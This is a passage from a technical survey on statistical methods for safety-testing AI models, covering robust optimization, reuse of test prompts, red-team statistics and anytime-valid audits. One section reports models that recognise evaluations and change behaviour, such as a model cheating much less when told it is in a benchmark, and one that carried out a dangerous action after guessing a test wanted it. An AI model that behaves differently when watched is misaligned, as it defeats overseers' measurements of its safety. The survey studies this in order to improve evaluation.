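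Li notes that the problem can be avoided by letting the neighborhood include scenarios that $Q$ never produces. The number of prompts needed then no longer depends on $Q$. However, such a total variation neighborhood doesn't help choose a setting for the filter. In the worst case, 10% of requests change from ones the setting handles correctly to harmful ones it lets through. This adds 0.1 to the expected loss of every setting that can fail, so their ranking stays the same. A range for the share of attacks is more useful because it affects some settings more than others.

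Li leaves the choice among several options to future work. For 20 settings, the union bound is enough. If every estimated worst-case loss is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one, the chosen setting's true worst-case loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best setting's.

### Prompts written by a language model

A language model can write thousands of test prompts at little expense. Sampling error then becomes small, and the main question is whether the generated prompts resemble real ones. In *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, Zhang and Li (2026) propose choosing the option with the best worst-case performance across generators whose parameters are close to those of the trained one.

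Let $g(x)$ be the true expected loss and $\hat U_N(x)$ the highest average loss on $N$ generated scenarios that any generator in the neighborhood gives. For a finite set of options, their theorem reduces to the following bound, which holds for all options at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$g(x) \le \hat U_N(x) + L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|X|/\alpha)}{N}} - \bar\mu.$$

The constant $L$ limits how sharply the loss can change with the generator's random input. The slack $\bar\mu$ is the smallest amount, over all options, by which the worst-case expected loss exceeds the true expected loss. Widening the neighborhood increases the slack, which can then cancel the sampling error completely, but it also makes $\hat U_N$ more pessimistic.

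The theorem assumes that some generator in the neighborhood reproduces the true distribution exactly, and generating more prompts can't test this assumption. The theorem also requires normally distributed random inputs and a loss that changes gradually, but a filter's loss jumps between 0 and 1. The same proof works for the filter if it uses Hoeffding's inequality, and about 7,500 generated prompts then reduce the sampling term to 0.02 for 20 settings. The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on how many parameters the generator has.

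Zhang and Li tested the method on share portfolios. In a controlled experiment, one trained generator served as the true market and a second learned from its output. The ordinary method predicted a utility of 0.0103 for its portfolios, and the robust method predicted a more cautious 0.0028. The true utility was 0.0045 for both, so the robust method did no better on the measure it was optimizing. However, its largest loss from a peak was 3.9%, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary method. On real share prices, the corresponding losses were 10.2% and 14.8%. The difference in average returns was small compared with the variation between runs.

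It would be difficult to search a large language model's parameters for the least favourable version. A developer could instead generate prompts with several models and instructions, and judge each setting by the generator on which it does worst. This also covers every mixture of those generators, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under the separate generators, but it doesn't cover attacks that none of them would produce.

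### Is the old setting still good enough?

Traffic changes all the time, but most changes don't affect which setting is best. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) therefore test whether the optimality gap of an existing decision exceeds a tolerance under the new distribution, rather than whether the distribution has changed.

Their method, RADAR, first infers the decision maker's unknown priorities from the old decision, assuming that it was optimal at the time. A developer who has written down the weights in the loss can skip this step. The method then splits the new data at random into two halves, uses the first to find the best current option, and compares the old option with it on the second. If $\hat\Delta$ is the average extra loss of the old option on the $m$ scenarios in the second half, and $s$ is its standard deviation, the test raises an alarm when

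$$\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\Delta-\varepsilon)}{s} > z_\alpha.$$

Suppose the developer judges 2,000 new prompts, and $s$ is 0.22 on the second thousand. An average extra loss of 0.035 gives a value of 2.16, above the cut-off of 1.645, so the developer should choose a new setting. An average of 0.025 gives 0.72, which raises no alarm even though the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the estimated gap converges to the true one, apart from any ambiguity about the priorities. If there is no ambiguity and enough old data to infer the priorities precisely, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ in large samples. The chance of detecting a gap that exceeds the tolerance by a fixed margin approaches 1. The proofs assume that the data from each period are independent and that the loss changes gradually with the decision and the priorities. The assumption about the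 loss is not a problem when the weights are known and the set of settings is finite.

In one experiment, images of clothing, footwear and accessories stood for demand, and the decision was how to divide shelf space. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 repetitions, for the largest shift of each kind:

| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
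| Change in the average image | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the distribution | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the old decision's loss | 6% | 4% |

Only RADAR distinguished well between the two kinds of shift, although it missed about a third of the harmful ones. The researchers also applied it to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from 2011 to 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a test for changes in the data raised one at every check. The zones the city adopted in 2019 reduced workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by then.

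RADAR keeps the old decision unless the data show that it is bad, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm is inconclusive. For a safety setting, the burden of proof should be reversed. A developer can do this by keeping the old setting only if the upper limit on its gap, calculated from fresh prompts, is below the tolerance.

### When the model recognizes the test

All these remedies assume that a request produces the same loss in a test as in real use. This fails if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. The loss is then $G_{\text{test}}(x,\xi)$ during testing and $G_{\text{use}}(x,\xi)$ in real use. Even with prompts from the right distribution, the sample average converges to $\mathbb{E}_P[G_{\text{test}}]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}_P[G_{\text{use}}]$. Importance weighting does not correct this, because it reweights the prompts without changing the losses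 measured on them. Realistic wording may not prevent recognition either, because simulated files or tools can also reveal the test.

Current models are good at recognizing tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

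A model's unprompted comments don't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such mentions in safety tests with those in real traffic, which can expose an unrealistic test, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

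For a safety decision, the important quantity is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement. The experiment used a task that tempts an agent to cheat, with and without an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
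|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer using a test as obvious as the labelled one would report a rate of 7% for Fable 5.2, and running more episodes would only narrow the interval around 7%. The true rate in real use could even be above 34%, since the model may sometimes have recognized the test without the added sentence. The experiment covers only one task and one such sentence, and its author calls the results tentative.

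*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, provides less direct evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the most blatant hazards may make a model both more suspicious and more careful. The study found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test, concluded that the test probably called for the dangerous action, and carried it out.

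In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released together with Fable 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the reported harm rates up or down.

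Running the same episodes with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. After release, the developer can judge a random sample of real interactions, as Pinterest does with posts. This measures $G_{\text{use}}$ directly, but too late to inform the release decision.

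## Fixing failures and retesting on the same prompts

When a model fails on some test prompts, the developer usually fixes the failures and runs the same prompts again. The fix may be a new filter rule or further training, and the developer can repeat the process until the model passes. Such a pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, because the developer used the prompts to design the version that passed.

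The SAA bound as stated doesn't cover a model that was fixed and retested on the same prompts. Its proof calculates how often a random sample would make a given bad setting look good, which only works if the developer chose the setting before seeing the sample. A setting designed around the failures in a sample can look good on that sample every time. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer adds those 30 prompts, word for word, to a blocklist. The measured harm rate falls from 3% to zero, but the rate in real use stays at about 3% because users rarely send exactly the same wording.

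### Counting the possible histories

The developer can repair the bound if each test reveals very little. Suppose a separate team keeps the prompts hidden and reports only "pass" or "fail" after each round. The next fix can then depend on the prompts only through the earlier reports. After $k$ rounds there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, each leading to one decision set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, apply the union bound to all such histories. For the filter, this gives

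$$N \ge \frac{3\sigma^2_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|X|\,2^k}{\alpha}.$$

Ten rounds raise the number of prompts needed from 2,247 to 4,847, or about 260 more per round. These 4,847 prompts cover the choice made in every round, because the developer could test at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ different decision sets. Any two settings in the same set must still differ on at most 5% of requests.

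Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this count into a tool that tests each new version of a model. The basic method needs about 46,000 labelled examples to measure one version's accuracy to within 1 percentage point with an error probability of 0.0001. For 32 versions, it needs 63,000 if the developers see no results until the end, and 157,000 if they learn after each version whether it passed. Using a new test set for every version would take about 2 million in total.

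They also describe a rule that needs fewer prompts: replace the test set as soon as a version passes. Every earlier report on the current set must then have been a fail, so ten rounds have only ten possible histories. Under this rule, the filter example needs 3,111 prompts for ten rounds and 3,974 for a hundred. For a release test that allows no failures, allowing ten attempts raises the number of clean prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1% from 299 to 528.

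More detailed reports require many more prompts:

| What each report reveals | Prompts for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with a new test set after the first pass | 3,111 |
| Pass or fail | 4,847 |
| Harm rate to the nearest percentage point | 19,554 |
| Exact number of failures | about 42,200 |
| Pass or fail in each of 16 policy areas | 43,836 |
| Which prompts failed | No number is enough |

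The requirement in the last row cannot be met even for one round. Each of the $N$ prompts can pass or fail, so there are $2^N$ possible reports, and the formula requires $N$ to be at least $2{,}247 + 260N$. The shortfall grows as prompts are added.

A developer who sees just ten of the failed prompts can still get a guarantee from the remaining prompts. But the ten could be any ten in the sample, and allowing for every combination takes about 36,000 prompts, while a fresh set needs only 2,247.

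### Many small hints

Even yes-or-no answers can mislead if there are enough of them. Dwork and colleagues simulated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They put half the records in a training set and kept the other half for checking, as a holdout set.

Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets and was large enough in each. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined them by vote into a classifier, which correctly labeled over 63% of the holdout set. The analyst had used the holdout set only to confirm attributes one at a time, but together those checks revealed enough about its labels to distort the final score.

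*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only scores. The attacker submits random guesses at the hidden labels, keeps the guesses that score better than chance, and submits their majority vote. With $k$ guesses and $n$ labels, the false improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a normal approximation, 1,000 guesses at 4,000 labels would lower the measured error rate from 50% to about 39%, although the attacker has learned nothing that helps on new data.

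### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to make a holdout set reusable. In safety testing, the developer would have an open set of prompts to work with and a hidden set for checking. Each time the developer asks for the average loss of a new version, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. It computes the average loss on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the average from the open set, so the developer learns only that the sets agree.
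3. If they differ by more, it returns the average from the hidden set plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of releasing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. Since no single hidden prompt has much influence on the answers, the developer can't tailor a fix to it. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and when the researchers made 20 attributes truly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier.

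The method makes the answers less accurate. The simulation used a threshold of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much, which is twice the tolerance in the filter example. The formal guarantee also requires about 26 million hidden prompts to keep ten answers within 0.02 of the truth with an error probability of 0.05, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and the simulation used less cautious ones.

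### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is for competitions in which participants submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. It compares the average loss of each new submission with the best loss reported so far. If the new loss is lower by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of the step and reports the result as the new best. Otherwise it repeats the old best. The attack above gets little information this way, because most random guesses don't improve on the best loss.

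Participants therefore get no score for a version that is worse or only slightly better. The worst-case error also shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many prompts instead of the usual four. For ten rounds with a step of 0.01 and a sampling error of 0.01, the published bound requires over 4 million prompts, because it allows for about 100 improvements, although ten rounds can produce at most ten.

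A second version of the Ladder has no fixed step and reports an improvement only if it exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in loss. With 2,247 prompts and a variance of 0.05, this threshold is about 0.005. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the resulting ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's own.

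Later papers report weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a sample size proportional to the number of accounts a participant controls.

### From linear to square-root growth

Suppose a developer asks for the average losses of $k$ versions, using the earlier answers to design each new one. If the answers are plain sample averages, the number of prompts needed for a precision of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $k/\varepsilon^2$. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that methods based on differential privacy need only about $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Testing 100 times as many versions then takes about 10 times as many prompts,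 instead of 100 times as many.

The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) reports that no method can improve on the square root in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ prompts. The Ladder avoids this limit because it tracks only the best result instead of estimating every version's loss.

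For a developer who retests ten or even a hundred times, the simple count is more useful. It grows linearly, but a hundred pass-or-fail reports take only 28,240 prompts in the filter example.

### Little overfitting on older benchmarks

The theory describes the worst case, and researchers who looked for overfitting from ordinary reuse found little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that the field had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures closely and collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

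The drop was smaller for later models, whose designers had seen more results from the old test. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have had the largest one. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, which is a distribution error of the kind in the previous section. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers also retested models that recognize handwritten digits on "lost" digits that almost nobody had used before, and the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one.

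Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner comparison, because the organizers usually split one test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the differences were typically below one percentage point. The few large gaps occurred where the test set was very small or the split was not random. The paper suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also finds that public and private scores generally move together.

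One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another, which is that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so trying one more of them adds less chance of a lucky score than trying an unrelated one would.

This evidence is only partly reassuring for safety testing. Kaggle participants saw scores but not the hidden labels, whereas a developer who fixes failures usually reads the prompts and the judged answers. Safety test sets are also smaller. The largest of the eight suites Kaur compared has 2,100 prompts.

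### Recent evidence on language models

Language-model benchmarks often report many scores at once, which weakens the Ladder's protection. A version that sets no overall record may still be the best in one category, so more submissions reveal something new. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) covers the case where users can weight the criteria as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of $\log k$, the required sample rises to the order of $\sqrt{k}$.

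Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks, running 250 trials on each. The attack generated thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models, then took a majority vote of the rules that looked good. The combined rule ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials when the attacker saw the category scores of every submission that no earlier submission had beaten in every category. The rate was 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. The attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

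*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied AI agents that develop models on their own. On eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so limited feedback need not slow development. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

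The study also suggests a way to check a fix. A fresh agent receives a description of the strategy, at most 32 or 64 tokens long, and tries to reproduce the result without the validation data. Genuine improvements mostly survived this test, while false ones disappeared. A developer could similarly test whether a fresh agent can recreate a safety fix from a short description, without seeing the failed prompts. This is a practical check rather than a proof, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows so many 32-token messages that the counting formula would require about 136,000 prompts.

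### Training on the failed prompts

Choosing the version with the best score can make a model look safer than it is, but only by as much as chance already varied the scores. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model all have a true harm rate of 10%. If their results on 1,000 prompts were independent, the best one would show a rate of about 7%. By contrast, training a single version to refuse the 100 or so prompts it failed can bring its measured rate to zero in one round. The training may also make the model safer on other prompts, but retesting on the same prompts can't measure by how much.

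*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained small T5 models, an older type of language model, on the test items of HELM Lite, a collection of ten tasks. One of these models beat the leaderboard's best score on nine of the ten. On MMLU it scored 93.8%, compared with 80.9% for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Rewording the failed prompts before training doesn't solve the problem. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), models trained on paraphrased questions about images still got inflated scores on the original questions.

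Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a developer has trained on a test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) used 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones to test ten models that screen requests for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the training data. But many of the new prompts disguise harmful requests as business or research, and 135 of the 145 are harmful, whereas the public set includes hundreds of harmless prompts. The drop could therefore reflect harder prompts and a different mix of harmful and harmless ones.

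Rewording the public prompts would keep the mix the same, but it isn't a clean test either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer the original correctly and fail a paraphrase, and in many other cases fail the original and answer a paraphrase correctly. Some of what looks like memorization may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) says that tuning on the test set is common and that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every model in a comparison is tuned this way. If all the models gain about equally, their ranking could still be right. But a release decision depends on the harm rate itself, which would still be distorted.

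### Fresh prompts, a sealed set or limited feedback?

Reusing hidden prompts saves the work of writing new ones, but if a fix changes the model, the developer has to judge its answers again every round. For ten rounds of the filter example, the options compare as follows:

| Approach | Prompts | Judged answers | Failures the developer can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts every round | 31,110 | 31,110 | All |
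| Hidden prompts, pass or fail | 4,847 | 48,470 | None |
| Hidden prompts, replaced after the first pass | 3,111 | Up to 31,110 | None |
| Open set for fixing, sealed set used once | 2,247 plus the open set | 2,247 plus those on the open set | Those in the open set |

If the developer can draw prompts from a log of past requests with almost no effort, fresh prompts are the best choice. They take no more judging than the hidden sets, and the developer can study every failure. They must be new random draws, since prompts that testers write to probe the latest fix need a different analysis.

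When experts have to write the prompts, dividing them into an open set and a sealed set makes better use of them. The developer can train on the open set as much as necessary, because the guarantee comes only from the sealed one. The weak point of this approach is handling a failure on the sealed set. If the developer makes that set large enough for ten attempts from the start, with 3,111 prompts instead of 2,247, they can fix the model and retest it on the same prompts, provided they learn only that it failed. Renggli and colleagues suggest giving a used-up test set to the developers for further work, so the prompts aren't wasted.

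The open and sealed sets must not share templates. Otherwise, training on one variant in the open set can fix failures on other variants in the sealed set without making the model safer elsewhere. The sealed set is also hard to keep secret when a failure is serious. If the model answers a sealed prompt with working instructions for a weapon, the developer needs to see the answer and fix the cause, and should then replace the whole sealed set before testing again.

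## Red teams that choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a model misbehave. When one kind of request produces a harmful answer, the team sends more requests like it. This finds failures efficiently, but it breaks the SAA bound's assumptions that prompts are drawn independently and that they come from the distribution of real requests.

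In the earlier example, the model's harm rate was 0.1% on ordinary requests, 2% on sensitive ones and 30% on attacks, or 0.49% across all traffic. If a red team sends 100 requests of each type, notices that attacks work best, and sends 700 more attacks, it can expect about 242 failures in 1,000 tests. That is roughly 50 times the rate in real use.

Prompts from a search can also distort the choice between settings. The two tied filter settings from earlier each wrongly answer a different 2% of requests. If the team searches against the first setting until it has 50 failures, and the developer then scores both settings on those 50 prompts, the first has an average loss of 1 and the second an average loss of 0. SAA would select the second setting even if it were much worse on all other requests.

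### What the search's failure rate measures

Let $Z_t$ be 1 if test $t$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Let $p_t$ be the probability of that failure, given the chosen prompt and everything that happened before. However the team chose the prompt, the difference $D_t = Z_t - p_t$ has an expected value of zero given the past. Mathematicians call such quantities martingale differences. They can depend on one another, but they are uncorrelated, because for any earlier test $s$

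$$\mathbb{E}[D_s D_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_s\,\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid \text{past}]\big] = 0.$$

The variance of their average over $n$ tests is therefore at most $1/(4n)$, the same limit as for independent tests, and so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n Z_t - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n p_t \to 0.$$

The failure rate that a red team reports estimates the average failure probability of the prompts it chose. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for martingale differences, so it applies even when the team chooses each prompt after seeing earlier answers. With 1,000 tests, the reported rate is within 4.3 percentage points of that average with at least 95% probability. More tests narrow this margin, but they don't bring either number closer to the harm rate in real use.

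In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how far failure rates on fixed and adaptive prompts can differ. In their automated red team, one model writes the tests, a second answers them, and a third judges the answers. Each judgment influences what the first model tests next. In one experiment, Kimi K2.6 answered tests from every pairing of seven writers with the same seven models as judges, for 49 runs. Its failure rate was 0% to 5.5% on the original fixed prompts, depending on the judge, and 8.1% to 77.0% in the adaptive runs. These failures include unsupported claims and needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

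Most of the variation came from the model that wrote the tests. The average rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the writer and 57.8% with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, the running rate, averaged over the seven judges, barely changed from 57.73% after 225 tests to 57.83% after 285. The martingale argument predicts this convergence for a search that has settled into a stable pattern. Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. They also call the gaps descriptive because they report no confidence intervals. The adaptive runs also used rewritten prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from reacting to earlier answers.

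Attack success rates from an adaptive search are hard to compare between two models. According to *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming from Stanford AIMS Lab, two rates are comparable only if they use the same distribution of goals and the same counting rule, and if the judge makes errors equally often in both cases. An adaptive search usually fails the first condition because it gives each model a different mix of tests.

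### When the developer knows the selection probabilities

If a program picks the prompts at random, with probabilities that it records, the developer can correct for the selection. Suppose the program picks prompt $i$ from a pool of $N$ with probability $q_t(i)$, which may depend on all earlier results. If the prompt has loss $\ell_i$, the developer records $\ell_i/(N q_t(i))$. The expected value of this number, given the past, is

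$$\sum_{i=1}^N q_t(i)\,\frac{\ell_i}{N q_t(i)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i,$$

the average loss over the pool. As with the importance weights for a mismatched test distribution, every prompt that could cause a loss must have some chance of selection, but these weights can change after every result.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply this idea to labels that require expert work. They use an estimator from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that never picks the same item twice. At test $m$, uniform selection would give each remaining item a probability of $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. If the program picked its item with probability $q_m$ instead, and $M$ of the $N$ items are to be tested in total, the result gets the weight

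$$w_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m-q_m}{q_m}.$$

The weight is 1 if $q_m = u_m$, and above 1 if the item was less likely to be chosen than under uniform selection. The ideal probabilities are proportional to the losses, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that these probabilities always give a lower variance than random sampling. Since nobody knows the losses in advance, a second model has to predict them.

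Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a small model with a few examples in its prompt can make these predictions for a much larger one. This typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. In one case, active testing performed poorly because the dataset contained many wrong labels. For rare harms, the main danger is a prompt that causes a failure the predicting model didn't expect. That prompt is unlikely to be selected, so its result gets a large weight if it is, and can change the whole estimate.

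Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, choose between groups of test items instead. Their algorithm starts with a random-looking pool, assumed to be i.i.d. draws from the task, and repeats four steps:

1. It divides the pool into groups in which it expects similar losses, based on the results so far.
2. It estimates the average loss and a margin of error for each group, and weights the groups by their share of the pool.
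3. It finds the group where another test would reduce the overall margin most.
4. It tests a new item from that group, and stops once the overall margin is small enough.

The paper reports savings of 20% to 40% of the test items across benchmarks. At the smallest margin the full dataset could support, the savings were only 5% to 10% on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

The proof assumes the groups are fixed, but the algorithm redraws them using the same results it averages. *CELEUS* (2026) reports a simulation in which the algorithm's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with a stated rate of 5%. Wang and colleagues saw no misses in their own experiments, but they ran each simulated scenario only 20 times.

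*CELEUS* records the selection probabilities, gives every remaining item a minimum chance, and weights the results. On three benchmarks it needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than random sampling with the same kind of guarantee, including 3,242 instead of 8,144 on MMLU. Leaving the weights out of its estimate caused a bias of 1 to 2 percentage points, as large as many harm rates. The label counts are for an interval 5 percentage points wide, so a developer would need more labels to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 3%.

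### A test that allows any choice of prompts

A human red team can't say how likely it was to choose each prompt, so it has no weights to correct its average. It can still test a claim about the prompts themselves, such as "no prompt in this class fails more than 1% of the time".

The test works like a series of bets against the claim. The team starts with a stake of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

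$$1 + \lambda\,(Z - 0.01),$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The team rejects the claim if the stake ever reaches 20. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet and must lie between 0 and 100, so that the stake can't become negative.

With $\lambda = 10$, a failure multiplies the stake by 10.9 and a pass multiplies it by 0.9. Two failures and 16 passes give $10.9^2 \times 0.9^{16} \approx 22.0$, which is enough to reject the claim. With 17 passes the stake would be 19.8, which is too low to reject it. Three failures are enough to reject the claim with up to 39 passes. If the team finds prompts that fail 20% of the time, it has a 90% chance of rejecting the claim within 18 tests.

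If the claim is true, then $p_t \le 0.01$ for every prompt the team could choose, and the expected multiplier given the past is

$$1 + \lambda\,(p_t - 0.01) \le 1.$$

The stake therefore never grows on average, whichever prompt comes next. Suppose the team stops and rejects the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20. The expected final stake is still at most 1, so the probability of a false rejection is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality. The stake is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

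The argument doesn't depend on how the team chose its prompts or when it stopped. An ordinary p-value lacks this property because it requires a fixed sample size, as *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains. The sequential stopping rules for the optimality gap also allow repeated checks, but their guarantee holds only in large samples, while the e-value guarantee holds from the first test.

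The team may change $\lambda$ from test to test if it sets each value before seeing that test's result. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) states the same condition for its version of the method. With a larger $\lambda$, the stake grows faster after failures but shrinks more with each pass. With $\lambda = 10$, the stake tends to grow only if the chosen prompts fail more than about 4.2% of the time, so a team that expects a failure rate of 2% should use a smaller $\lambda$.

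The team also has to count every scored answer, including the passes. It may try a prompt in private first, as long as the scored answer is new. If the judge wrongly flags more than 1% of harmless answers, the test can reject a true claim. If the developer patches the model during the campaign, the test has to start again unless the claim covers every version.

Rejecting the claim shows that the model fails more than 1% of the time on at least one of the chosen prompts, but it doesn't show how often users send such prompts. For a large class of prompts, the claim is also so strict that few models would satisfy it.

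### Auditing groups of inputs

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test a more realistic claim, which concerns groups of inputs with a minimum share of traffic. Let $V(S)$ be the system's average score on group $S$, where 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of inputs and has $V(S)$ below a threshold $q$. The paper sets up two opposing hypotheses:

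- **The model's hypothesis:** there is no failure mode.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** by test $m$ at the latest, the auditor's search will have reached groups that are failure modes, and will stay on such groups from then on.

In each round, the auditor uses all earlier results to pick a group, draws a random input from it and scores the answer. To test the hypothesis about the model, the procedure divides the probability of the result under a lower accuracy by its probability under accuracy $q$, then multiplies a stake by this ratio. This is the same kind of bet as before. For instance, the multiplier with $\lambda = 10$ equals the likelihood ratio of a 10.9% failure rate against a 1% rate.

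The paper compares four versions of this test. The simplest always bets on the same lower accuracy, and the second estimates that accuracy from earlier results. The other two spread the initial stake over many possible starting times, so passes that occur before the auditor has learned where to look use up only part of the stake.

From test $m$ onwards, a second stake is bet against the auditor's hypothesis, using an accuracy above $q$. The audit ends when either stake reaches 20. The auditor has detected a failure mode if it is the first stake, and the system has passed this audit if it is the second.

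Zhou and colleagues prove three theorems:

1. If the auditor's strategy is certain to settle on a failing group eventually whenever one exists, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as $m$ grows. Passing the audit then means that the system has no failure mode.
2. Before test $m$, no valid test at level $\alpha$ can reject the auditor's hypothesis with a probability above $\alpha$, even if it is false. Up to that point, the auditor might still be about to find a failure mode.
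3. The two tests together have an error probability of at most $\alpha$, without any correction for running both, because the two hypotheses can't both be true.

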